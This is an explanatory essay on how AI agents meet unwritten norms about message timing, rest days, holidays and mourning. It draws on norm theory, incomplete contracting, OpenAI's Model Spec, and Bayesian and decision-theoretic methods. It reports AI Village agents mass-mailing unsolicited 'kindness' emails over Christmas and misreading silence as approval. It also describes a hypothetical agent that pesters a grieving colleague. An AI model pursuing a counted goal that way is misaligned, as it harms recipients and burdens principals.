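# Unwritten Social Norms and AI Agents: Timing, Holidays, Rest and Bereavement

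## What unwritten norms are and where agents meet them

Social norms are shared standards of acceptable behaviour, and breaking them tends to draw disapproval. Many apply to particular times, such as the hours when colleagues should leave one another alone, the days a community keeps free and the weeks after a death. AI agents are systems that take actions over several steps, such as sending messages, booking rooms or posting, rather than only answering questions. They now encounter these norms when they write to people who are off duty, at prayer or in mourning, often with no mention of this in the agents' instructions.

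### A contract due on Monday

At seven on a Thursday evening in November, a manager in London tells an agent to get three colleagues, Elin, Daniel and Ruth, to sign off on a contract by Monday. Elin works in Stockholm, where it is eight o'clock, and finished for the day hours ago. Daniel keeps the Jewish Sabbath from shortly before sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, and during that time he does no work and leaves his phone off. In London in November, the Sabbath begins before the office closes. Ruth's father died on Tuesday. The manager mentions none of this and may not know all of it.

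An agent that does exactly what the request says writes to all three at once. Because it has a deadline and gets no replies, it writes again. Elin gets a work request in the evening. The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) describes messaging staff outside working hours in her country as "a workplace no-no". Daniel had planned to read the contract on Sunday, but when he turns on his phone on Saturday night, he finds four reminders, the last one copied to his boss. Ruth gets a message that says "just a friendly nudge!" on the morning of the funeral.

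By Monday the agent may well have its three signatures, and the manager has no reason to think anything went wrong. The agent could easily have avoided each of these harms by holding Elin's message until Friday morning, telling Daniel on Friday that Sunday would be soon enough, and asking the manager whether somebody else could sign for Ruth.

The manager is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Elin, Daniel and Ruth are recipients, people who did not instruct the agent but are affected by its actions. The specification is everything written down to direct the agent: its developer's rules, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys it) and the user's request. Like the incomplete contracts that economists study, the specification leaves out most situations.

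An agent's real instructions can cover very little. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces an unprompted email in which an agent described its instructions. According to the email, the agent had a server, a wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. Its three rules covered borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human, but not whom it could write to or when.

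### What makes something a norm

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others follow it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, put this in terms of precedent: change the precedents that people remember and their behaviour changes too. A norm adds enforcement. A sanction is any response that penalises a breach, from a rebuke to silence or exclusion, and Leibo and colleagues count a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning stands behind it. (They use "sanction" for approval as well.)

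They also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people follow but cannot put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. An unwritten norm, whether explicit or implicit, is one that a group follows and enforces but that the agent's specification does not state. "Don't chase Daniel on a Saturday" is easy to write down and may even be in the staff handbook, but it is unwritten for the agent if nobody gave the agent the handbook.

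In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) describes what people must believe for a norm to exist, distinguishing empirical from normative expectations. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do, such as "people on this team don't write after six." Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do, such as "people on this team think I shouldn't write after six, and may hold it against me if I do."

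Her earlier chapter *The Rules We Live By* gives the full conditions. A rule R, for situations of type S, is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of that population:

- knows that R exists and applies to S, and
- prefers to conform to R *on condition* that enough others conform, and that enough others expect them to conform (for some people the possibility of sanctions has to be there too).

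The condition lets us test whether a behaviour is a norm by asking whether people would still do it if nobody expected them to. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but they would wear them anyway, so this is a shared habit. So is brushing one's teeth. If Ruth prefers email to phone calls whatever anybody else thinks, that is a private preference.

Bicchieri mentions a very religious person who wears a skullcap as part of a compact with God. That person would wear it whatever others did, and so is not following a convention. Daniel probably keeps the Sabbath in the same way. The norm, if Daniel's office has one, is his colleagues' practice of leaving him alone on Saturdays, which depends on their believing that others do the same and would disapprove of someone who didn't. The agent has to follow that norm even though it does not have to keep the Sabbath itself.

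Rest days in general involve both a convention and a norm. Which days an office closes is largely a convention, since Friday and Saturday work as well as Saturday and Sunday if everyone keeps to the same ones. The expectation that people should not push work at each other on those days is a norm. On Bicchieri's account, a lone person who departs from a convention mostly hurts himself, while breaking a norm always hurts others.

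She models this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Late messages fit the model reasonably well. Two colleagues can each write to the other at night or hold back. The one who writes gets an answer by morning, but the message ruins the other's evening. The table ranks the outcomes for one of them, using Bicchieri's orderings for the game before and after a norm takes hold.

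| Outcome | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| I write late, my colleague holds back | best | third |
| Both hold back | second | best |
| Both write late | third | second |
| I hold back, my colleague writes late | worst | worst |

Without a norm, a person does better by writing late whatever a colleague does, but a norm makes holding back the best choice when the colleague also holds back. Bicchieri attributes the drop in the first row to sanctions, which in an office might mean a cool reply or a reputation for emailing at midnight. Some people hold back simply because they think the expectation is fair.

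An agent has no evening to protect, and a chilly reply doesn't affect it unless someone has built it to take such replies into account. By default, it plays the game in the middle column. Any damage to reputation falls on the principal, who may never have seen the message.

### Norms about time

Many norms depend on context. Leibo and colleagues give the example of loud speech, which is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema. People in a cinema can see where they are, but with norms about time, the sender of a message often can't see what makes it unacceptable. "Please sign the attached by Monday" is unobjectionable at ten on an ordinary Friday morning, but not on the morning of a funeral the recipient is attending. A filter that checks outgoing messages for rudeness would pass it both times, because the wording is the same.

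An agent may have trouble finding the facts it needs. Elin's working hours may be in a directory. Daniel's calendar may show Saturday as free because nobody ever books anything on it. Ruth's loss may not be in any system the agent can reach, though half the office heard about it on Wednesday. Asking the recipient, the usual way to get missing information, does not work well either, because the question would itself arrive at the wrong time.

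Past behaviour is a weaker guide to unwritten norms than it looks. *The Rules We Live By* points out that when a group prohibits something, an observer mostly sees nobody doing it, and cannot tell whether it is prohibited or just doesn't happen without learning what people believe. This is why newcomers to a country pick up such rules slowly, by trial and error. An agent with a year of office email might find almost no messages sent on Saturdays, which is equally consistent with a norm against Saturday messages and with nobody having had anything to say.

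The archive can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose everyone on a team answers email at eleven at night and hates it, but assumes the others approve. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm that almost nobody likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a small example of the same misperception: every landlord interviewed in one study was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An agent that learned from the team's archive would have the right empirical expectation, that people answer email late, but would wrongly conclude that late messages are welcome.

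The manager gave the instruction, will judge the result and may rate the agent's work, but the harm falls on Elin, Daniel and Ruth, who do none of these things. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object that people usually describe AI alignment as a relation between a human principal's intent and an agent's behaviour, which leaves out everyone else. They would rather ask whether the agent behaves appropriately in the community where it acts. In the contract example, pestering Ruth seems to fail the manager's intent too, since a decent manager does not want a grieving colleague pestered. But that doesn't help much in practice, because the manager only finds out if Ruth complains.

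### When the sender is an agent

Human senders often breach these norms too, but their own limits protect recipients by accident. A person who chases three signatures over a weekend gives up some of their own weekend, and most would rather not. An agent can send the fourth reminder at three in the morning as easily as it sent the first.

An agent can also write to many people. AI Village is a public experiment in which a group of agents with their own email accounts pursue goals that the organisers set. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that on 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many kind acts as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, some of them on Christmas Eve and Christmas Day, and carefully checked that each one had gone out. Hardly anyone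 replied, and according to the page's narrative, which a language model wrote, the agents interpreted the silence optimistically.

A person who sends dozens of friendly emails and hears nothing back can infer that they are unwelcome. Silence is one of the most common social sanctions, but it is easy to miss because it looks the same as a full inbox. The response that finally got through was a blunt one from the programmer Guido van Rossum, who wrote back "Stop." The programmer Simon Willison traced another of the messages, a Christmas Day email that enraged its recipient, Rob Pike. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reports that the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email only after they had already broken this norm.

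This is evidence about unsolicited mail, not really about holidays. None of the complaints quoted on either page is about the date, and the same emails would probably have annoyed the same people in March.

There is some evidence that people do not feel free to ignore a message just because a machine sent it, so its timing may still matter. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of a personal agent that belonged to one member of a group chat but was visible to all, cites an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people felt they had transgressed by ignoring an agent when the interface made it more socially prominent. If that holds for work messages, a message from an agent can intrude on Elin's evening as much as one from a person. Each group in the group-chat study also worked out its own norms for the agent, so norms for human senders may not apply to agents unchanged.

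*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) predicts that agents will learn society's general rules in training but will still need norms specific to a group or task. That split seems plausible for the contract. A current model can very likely explain what the Sabbath is and why people don't chase the bereaved, but it hasn't been told that Daniel keeps the Sabbath or that Ruth is bereaved, and it has no reason to check.

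### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can describe what an agent would need to know in order to hold back, but it can't show that any agent knows it. Controlled tests come closer. An experimenter changes the date or the recipient's situation, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the agent acts differently. Such tests usually involve invented recipients, and asking about a norm can change the result. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of AI agents play a game in which each could put between 0 and 10 units into a shared pot. Asking the agents each round what was typical and what was acceptable raised contributions in all four model families, by between 0.58 and 1.39 units. These were small, older models playing for points, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, an agent that does well when a test brings up norms may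 do worse in ordinary use, when nobody has mentioned them.

Studies of people are the best evidence of what recipients mind, and laws on contact outside working hours are the best evidence of what societies will enforce. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human senders. Research on technology and bereavement documents how systems fail mourners, but most of those systems are ordinary software. Field studies and incidents involve agents and real recipients, but they have no comparison group, and people tend to write up the ones that went wrong. They are therefore good evidence that a failure can happen, but not of how often it does. Across all these sources, there is much less direct evidence on holidays, rest and mourning than on norms in general.

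## Why specifications leave norms out

A more careful manager in London would have told the agent more about Elin, Daniel and Ruth, but nobody could mention everything that might matter. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem for decades in contracts between people, and much of the theory about AI agents and unwritten norms starts from that work. This theory is about norms in general, with holidays and mourning only as passing examples.

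### Incomplete contracts and implied terms

Someone who hires another person would ideally write what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that this is routinely impossible. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

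They argue that AI designers face the same difficulty when writing a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour. Several of the reasons they list also apply to the request about the contract.

| Why something is missing | In a contract between people | In the manager's request |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The parties did not foresee the circumstance | The manager forgot that Stockholm is an hour ahead |
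| Writing it down costs too much | Drafting the term takes more effort than it saves | Explaining three colleagues' weeks takes longer than emailing them |
| Nobody can observe or describe it | A court could not verify the term | The manager does not know about Ruth's father |
| People plan to fix it later | The parties expect to renegotiate | The manager expects to correct the agent if something goes wrong |

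"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses an example from earlier research on AI safety to explain why contracts full of gaps still work. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase of water stands in its path. Its reward function counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

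A contract includes more than its written terms. Courts and custom supply implied terms, including one that penalises a worker for breaking a vase. The worker might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or just feel ashamed. The employer can rely on these consequences too, which is why people are willing to sign incomplete contracts.

A reward function has no such supplement unless somebody builds one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents that can predict which actions a community would penalise, and that count the predicted disapproval as a cost even where the reward function doesn't cover those actions. They do not propose loading a community's norms into the agent, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. In their example, the boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and nobody cares about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred,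 and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. "Never break a vase" is the wrong rule in the first case, and "break it if lives are at stake" may be the wrong rule in the second.

They also borrow a result about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying teachers by test scores pulls effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. With the contract due on Monday, signatures are easier to count than colleagues' goodwill, so an agent that gets credit only for signatures has an incentive to send the fourth reminder. On this argument, a weaker reward for signatures might produce better behaviour overall.

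### Rules with no material value

Predicting disapproval is harder than the vase example suggests, because groups also penalise things that seem not to matter. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) separate important rules from what they call silly rules. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, gives someone else a direct material benefit, while following a silly rule, such as a dress code that requires a head covering, does not. They chose the word "silly" to shock, and stress that these rules can mean a great deal to the people who keep them.

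One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day on it. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow over a grill. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that kept only the steps that make an arrow fly would drop much of this and break the group's norms. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

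Why would a group go to this trouble? The authors suggest that silly rules let members check, often and cheaply, whether people are still enforcing rules at all. Their model works like this:

- A group has 100 members. Some always punish a violation they witness, and the others never do. Members do not know the share of punishers.
- Members meet in random pairs, one as the possible victim and one as a bystander. An outsider breaks whichever rule applies, unless the bystander is a punisher.
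- Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.
- Punishers pay a small cost in every meeting to signal what they are.
- After each meeting, members update their estimate of the share of punishers. They can leave at any time for a payoff of 0, and it never makes sense for them to come back.

Ignoring signalling costs, a member benefits from staying only if more than half the members are punishers. The paper then varies the density of silly rules, meaning the share of meetings that such rules govern. The silly meetings are added to the important ones, so at a density of 0.9 a member has about nine silly meetings for each important one.

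A member's belief consists of two counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers, and the estimated share of punishers is α/(α+β). In a long-settled group the counts start at 30 and 20, which gives 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or about 0.59. After a shock to confidence the counts are 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and staying in the group no longer looks worthwhile. Silly rules help because they give members many more observations at little risk.

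The simulations covered 1,000 groups for each setting. When members were confident and 60% were punishers, silly rules only did harm, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became more burdensome. The result reversed when members were less confident but the true share of punishers was still 60% and the burden of signalling was low. About 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. In a last set of runs, the true share fell to 40%, so membership was no longer worthwhile. Groups with many silly rules then collapsed sooner, which was better for their members.

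This shows that rules that look pointless could be useful, but not that any real custom exists for this reason. The model also assumes that the same people punish both kinds of violation, so enforcement of one perfectly predicts enforcement of the other. A real office might enforce its dress code strictly but tolerate midnight emails.

Dress and greetings fit the definition fairly well, since nobody is materially worse off if a guest wears the wrong colour to a funeral or offers the wrong hand. Holiday customs fit it only in part. Cards and decorations look silly in the technical sense, but leaving Daniel alone on Saturday gives him a day's rest, so that rule is important even though another group rests on a different day. Mourning customs fit badly, because a reminder on the morning of the funeral does Ruth no material harm, so on a strict reading the rule against sending it is silly, which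 can't be right. But if her distress counts as harm, the offence someone takes at a bare head might count too, and the two kinds of rule become harder to tell apart.

The distinction still helps an agent in two ways. Silly rules can differ between groups even for no reason, so an agent should expect condolence formulas to vary more than rules about keeping promises. And when an agent can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. If it has to tell Ruth tonight that her flight is cancelled, it can get the condolence formula wrong, but it should not copy in the whole office.

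Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what happens when many artificial agents join a group and ignore its silly rules. People might then get less information about whether anyone still cares about the important rules.

### Precedent instead of payoffs

Leibo and colleagues explain much the same behaviour without payoffs. They model a person as something like a language model, continuing patterns from memory. To make a decision, the person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. If every "hello" they remembered became "duck duck duck", they would start greeting people that way. Similarly, Christmas decorations are red and green because people continue the pattern they remember, and with a different history the colours might have been different.

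Disapproval also follows precedent, and people can learn from it without being its target. A newcomer who hears a colleague grumble about someone's midnight email learns something about the norm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat disapproval as a penalty, which a designer needs to add for an agent that doesn't feel it. In Leibo and colleagues' account, an agent that has read enough human grumbling may already have most of what it needs.

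They use this to argue that the older worry is out of date. Researchers once expected that a cleaning robot would need special instruction to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but language models can already distinguish the two. They say that when such systems fail, the failure looks more like forgetting a role than like indifference to side effects.

They seem right about knowledge, but the agents that sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails at Christmas 2025 count against the rest of the claim. Those agents could very probably have explained what spam is, but they had a goal and a way of counting successes, and they behaved much as the robot did with the vase. The incomplete-contract argument still holds, although what agents lack has changed. They now need less help to know that vases matter than to notice one in the room and give it weight when protecting it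 conflicts with their goal.

Leibo and colleagues think that people store implicit norms in trained habits and recall explicit ones as sentences. Informal rules have to be short enough to remember, which makes them too crude for complicated situations, a weakness they call the "poverty of proverbs". Written and unwritten norms can also conflict. A road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour may have an implicit norm of driving at 75. Similarly, an office handbook may ban email after six even though people in the office routinely send it.

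General norms also can't settle what is appropriate among people who know each other well, because that depends on their shared history. Leibo and colleagues quote a philosopher's story about Martha, who gets stranded overnight in Dallas and phones an old college friend without hesitating. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where another old friend lives, she would have hesitated, because she wouldn't have known whether an unexpected call was welcome or whether not calling would be a slight. An agent that writes on a manager's behalf often faces the same uncertainty, even when writing to colleagues who work down the hall from the manager.

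### What developers write about unstated norms

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a published description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default on following relevant social norms. It also makes care one of five core values, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect, which as written covers Elin, Daniel and Ruth.

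Under the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should interpret instructions in light of plausible unstated goals, including those of third parties. They should also minimize side effects, such as sending an email, and prefer methods that disrupt other people as little as possible. This version is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, since the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the new one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

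But recipients have no authority under that text. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and by default gives no authority to anything that arrives through a tool, such as an email. If Elin's automatic reply asks people not to write after six, the agent can treat the request as information about what a reasonable manager would want, but not as an order.

The 2025 text also stops a model from pursuing goals nobody gave it. A model may advise a user about a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative to sort things out. So an agent that discovers Ruth's loss could hold its reminder and tell the manager, but it shouldn't send flowers. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and user to agree on a scope of autonomy, which sets out what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. The sample record has fields for tools, cost and a latest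 time, but whom the agent may disturb, and when, could only go in a free-text field.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, and so teach little about difficult cases. This matters for timing, because almost everyone agrees about the easy cases, and the difficult ones arise when something urgent comes up on somebody's day off. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The same article likens the revision to Anthropic's approach of guiding its Claude models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution.

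### Listing quiet hours and holidays

A developer could avoid much of this by writing down the missing norms, for instance by giving the agent a table of public holidays and an instruction to send nothing between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. in the recipient's time zone.

The case for explicit rules is stronger than the theory suggests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends them for reasons that apply well here: they make behaviour predictable, give people a text to cite when something goes wrong, and let evaluators test against them. They also help when a model can't see the whole situation, as is usual for an agent writing to someone in another city. Ordinary software can also enforce quiet hours. A mail server can hold a message until eight in the morning, whatever the agent decides.

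The list helps Daniel less. The Sabbath is not a public holiday in Britain, and it begins at sunset, so its start time changes each week. A developer could add sunset tables and the Jewish calendar, but would still have to tell the agent that Daniel keeps the Sabbath and that another Jewish colleague doesn't. That would mean asking every employee about their religion and keeping the answers up to date, and many employees would reasonably refuse to answer. The list doesn't help Ruth at all, because no calendar has an entry for her father's death.

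Lists also block messages that people want. A colleague who leaves at three to collect children may work again from nine and prefer to get the draft then. If the server room floods at two in the morning, the person in charge of it would rather be woken. The developer can add exceptions, but each one brings back some of the judgement that the list was supposed to replace. With an exception for emergencies, for example, the agent has to decide what counts as an emergency, and a manager with a Monday deadline may well think the deadline qualifies.

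An agent given a list of rules may also treat anything the list doesn't cover as allowed. If it is told not to send messages on public holidays, it might assume that any other day is fine, including the day of a funeral.

OpenAI concedes part of this. It does not expect everything that matters about a model's behaviour to be "reducible to explicit rules", and it compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings for cases its drafters didn't foresee. For message timing, a sensible compromise would treat the list as a minimum. The agent could decide on its own to hold back more messages than the list requires, but would need a person's approval to hold back fewer. This would have protected Elin and let the agent protect Daniel and Ruth if it learned the facts. It would fail in an emergency when nobody is awake to approve the message, so the developer would still have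 to name a few cases, such as fire or flood, in which the agent may send it without approval.

### Whether bad norms bind an agent

An agent that is good at recognizing norms will also recognize bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want it to predict a community's reactions "whatever its content", and a team that sneers at people who log off at six has a norm in this sense. If the agent only tries to avoid the sneers it predicts, it will learn to chase Elin for work at eleven at night.

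Leibo and colleagues say explicitly that appropriate does not mean good, and they give slavery as an example of a practice that people once thought appropriate. Research they cite offers a more ordinary example: necessary but unrewarding work falls disproportionately on women. Women volunteer for it more often, colleagues ask them more often, and they agree more often. An agent that assigned note-taking by precedent would keep giving it to the same people without being told to.

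There are decent arguments for following local norms anyway. Outsiders easily misjudge customs, and might wrongly dismiss the Awá's smoked feathers as a waste of time. Developers also have reason to be wary of imposing their own morality on everyone who uses their models. OpenAI gives this as a reason for having models follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves which instructions are good for society.

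But a norm is only a fact about what people do and what they disapprove of. An agent can use it to predict how people will receive a message, but that alone is not a reason to harm someone. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a team's habit of writing at midnight could help a model interpret a request, but the habit has no authority of its own, so an agent that waits until morning usually isn't disobeying anyone. If the manager explicitly orders the midnight message, the agent may politely object, but it should then respect the manager's decision unless the order breaks a higher rule. Elin has no say in that decision.

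Where nobody has given an order, it helps to consider who would be harmed if the agent got the norm wrong. Wrongly following a norm of restraint usually causes a few hours' delay, while wrongly following a norm of pressure takes up somebody's evening. This favours restraint, though not always. Suppose a team settles things by email on Friday nights and the agent leaves Daniel off the thread out of respect for the Sabbath. His day of rest is undisturbed, but he has no say in what the team decides. The agent would do better to ask the manager whether the decision can wait until Sunday.

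Agents that copy a bad norm may also strengthen it. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority with its own convention converted the entire group once it passed roughly 25% of members. It is unclear whether people would treat an agent's habits as precedent in the same way. If they do, a team whose agents send much of its email at night could develop a norm of night work that none of its members wanted.

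## How an agent could infer a norm and decide whether to wait

Holding Elin's message until morning makes sense if her colleagues probably have a norm against late messages and breaking it would do more harm than the delay. An agent can estimate the probability of such a norm with Bayesian inference, which revises a belief as evidence comes in. It can compare the harms using methods developed in the 1990s for deciding when a computer should interrupt its user. None of the experiments on either method involved holidays, rest days or mourning, so they are evidence about norms and interruptions in general.

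### Working back from behaviour to a norm

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) begins with an example set in a foreign cafeteria that has no signs. Someone carries a tray to a return point. This person may simply like returning trays, or everyone there may expect it. A second person leaves a tray behind, which makes a norm seem less likely. Then a third person scolds the second, which makes a norm seem likely again.

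The inference has four steps:

1. List the candidate norms, such as "return your tray".
2. Give each one a prior, the probability that it exists before anyone has done anything.
3. For each thing people do, estimate how probable it would be if the norm existed, and how probable if it didn't. These are the likelihoods.
4. Multiply the odds on the norm (the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't) by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The result is the starting point for the next observation.

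The third step depends on what people want for themselves. Carrying a dirty tray across a room is a small sacrifice, and people rarely make sacrifices for no reason, so they are much more likely to do it if there is a norm. They are about equally likely to eat the lunch either way, so eating it isn't evidence of a norm. In an office, the best evidence comes from times when someone had a reason to send a message but held back.

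People on a team also share norms, so an agent can learn them from everyone on the team and may need only a few observations of each person. Desires are more individual, so learning what Elin likes doesn't help the agent work out what Daniel likes.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason like this. They asked 200 American participants to rate probabilities in the tray story and in a similar one about littering. Participants were less confident that the norm existed after someone broke it, and more confident again if a bystander objected. A model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do predicted the average ratings closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93. A model that left out desires had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.46. But many participants were sure of the norm before anyone had acted, so the experiment is better evidence of how people revise a belief about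 a norm than of how they learn an unfamiliar one.

### Learning norms in Melting Pot

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, gave artificial agents the same kind of reasoning. (Zhi-Xuan is the Tan of the earlier paper.) They adapted Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of test games for groups of agents. In their version, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires the cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches them and has to infer which of 68 candidate norms they follow.

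The newcomer assumes that the others know the norms and plan sensibly around them. For each candidate norm, it calculates how good each action would be for another agent if that norm were in force, and treats better actions as more probable. An agent has little reason to walk past a ripe apple on someone else's land without a property norm, so each time the newcomer sees an agent do this, its belief in that norm rises.

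The Bayesian learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps, just by watching. Earlier agents that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Bayesian learner started with a list of possible norms that included the correct ones, had a good model of the game and could see everything everyone did. An agent in an office might get the list from a language model's general knowledge, but it would never see everything everyone does.

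The newcomer also learned norms that didn't exist. By the end of the runs with five real norms, it had found 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real. In one case it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The others never broke this rule, but only because the cleaner kept the river cleaner than that. Similarly, if a team sends no email on Wednesday afternoons because it is always in a meeting, an office agent could conclude that email is forbidden then. Other false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, which the newcomer accepted because it updated each candidate separately to save computation.

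It also missed a real norm, which required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer often failed to do this because it meant chasing the cleaner around the map. The newcomer took the failures as a sign that no such duty existed, and its average belief in the norm reached only 0.4 by the end.

### A worked example: no messages after 18:00

Suppose an agent joins Elin's team and considers whether the team has a norm of "no messages after 18:00". The numbers here are illustrative, and a real agent would have to estimate its own.

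| What the agent observes | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.20 |
| Ten evenings without a message | 0.95 each | 0.70 each | 0.84 |
| One message at 21:00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A colleague rebukes the sender | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Each silent evening multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Ten silent evenings multiply the odds by about 21, to 5.3, which is a probability of 0.84. The late message then divides the odds by six, to 0.88, and the rebuke multiplies them by 25, to 22.

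A single evening message undoes most of what the agent learned from two weeks of silence, because evenings are usually quiet even without a norm. The rebuke then raises the agent's belief in the norm by more than the message lowered it, because people hardly ever complain about a late message where nobody minds them. If the agent could see every response and nobody objected, its belief would instead fall from 0.47 to 0.31. But an agent that reads only email would wrongly lower its belief if somebody had complained in the corridor.

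The evidence from a sacrifice can be measured in the same way. Suppose a colleague finishes an email to Elin at seven in the evening and needs her answer by nine the next morning, but waits until eight that morning to send it. If the probability of this is 0.6 when the norm exists and 0.05 when it doesn't, one such evening is about as much evidence for the norm as eight ordinary silent evenings.

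### Comparing interruption with delay

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a way to turn such a belief into a decision. He used it in LookOut, an assistant that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut compared the expected value of stepping in with the expected value of doing nothing. The two are equal at one probability, so the program only had to check whether its estimate was above that threshold.

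For the late message, suppose a breach of the norm does 10 units of harm and a delay until morning does 2. If *p* is the probability that the norm exists, sending now has an expected harm of 10*p*, so waiting is better once *p* exceeds 0.2. More generally, the threshold is the harm from delay divided by the harm from a breach. The agent in the example should therefore wait at every stage after the ten silent evenings, even just after the 21:00 message, when the norm is slightly less likely to exist than not. But if the delay would do more than 10 units of harm, as when the server room is flooding, the agent should send the message even if it is certain that the norm exists.

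The costs are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), which dates from 1999, estimates them for email alerts. The cost of interrupting is an average over the things a person might be doing, including "private time", weighted by how likely each one is given the calendar, the time of day and the sounds in the office. The cost of delay is the rate at which a message loses value, multiplied by the time until the person would have read it without an alert.

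The contract deadline is Monday, so holding Elin's message from Thursday evening until Friday morning does almost no harm. If the harm from delay is 0.1 instead of 2, the threshold drops to 0.01, and the agent should wait even if it thinks a norm is very unlikely.

Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate how fast a message loses value. One of them rated 200 of his own messages for urgency, and his ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. That result is impressive for its time, but it comes from only one person's inbox.

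A more important difference than the age of these systems is that LookOut interrupted the person it worked for, who could adjust the thresholds after a bad experience. Elin can't adjust anything. The manager or the developer rates the harm of disturbing her at 10, and they can easily set it too low. An agent that learns these ratings from the manager's reactions will learn a lot about the harm of delay and almost nothing about the harm of breaching a norm.

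### Asking first and scheduling delivery

LookOut could also ask the user before acting, so it had two thresholds instead of one. It did nothing when there was little evidence that the user wanted help, asked when the evidence fell between the two thresholds, and acted when the evidence was strong.

An agent can add the same option to its calculation. Asking Elin would interrupt her, so suppose it asks the manager, who knows whether the norm exists. Asking adds a loss of 1. The agent then waits if the norm exists and sends if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 1 + 2*p*.

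| Belief in the norm | Send now | Wait until morning | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.47 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
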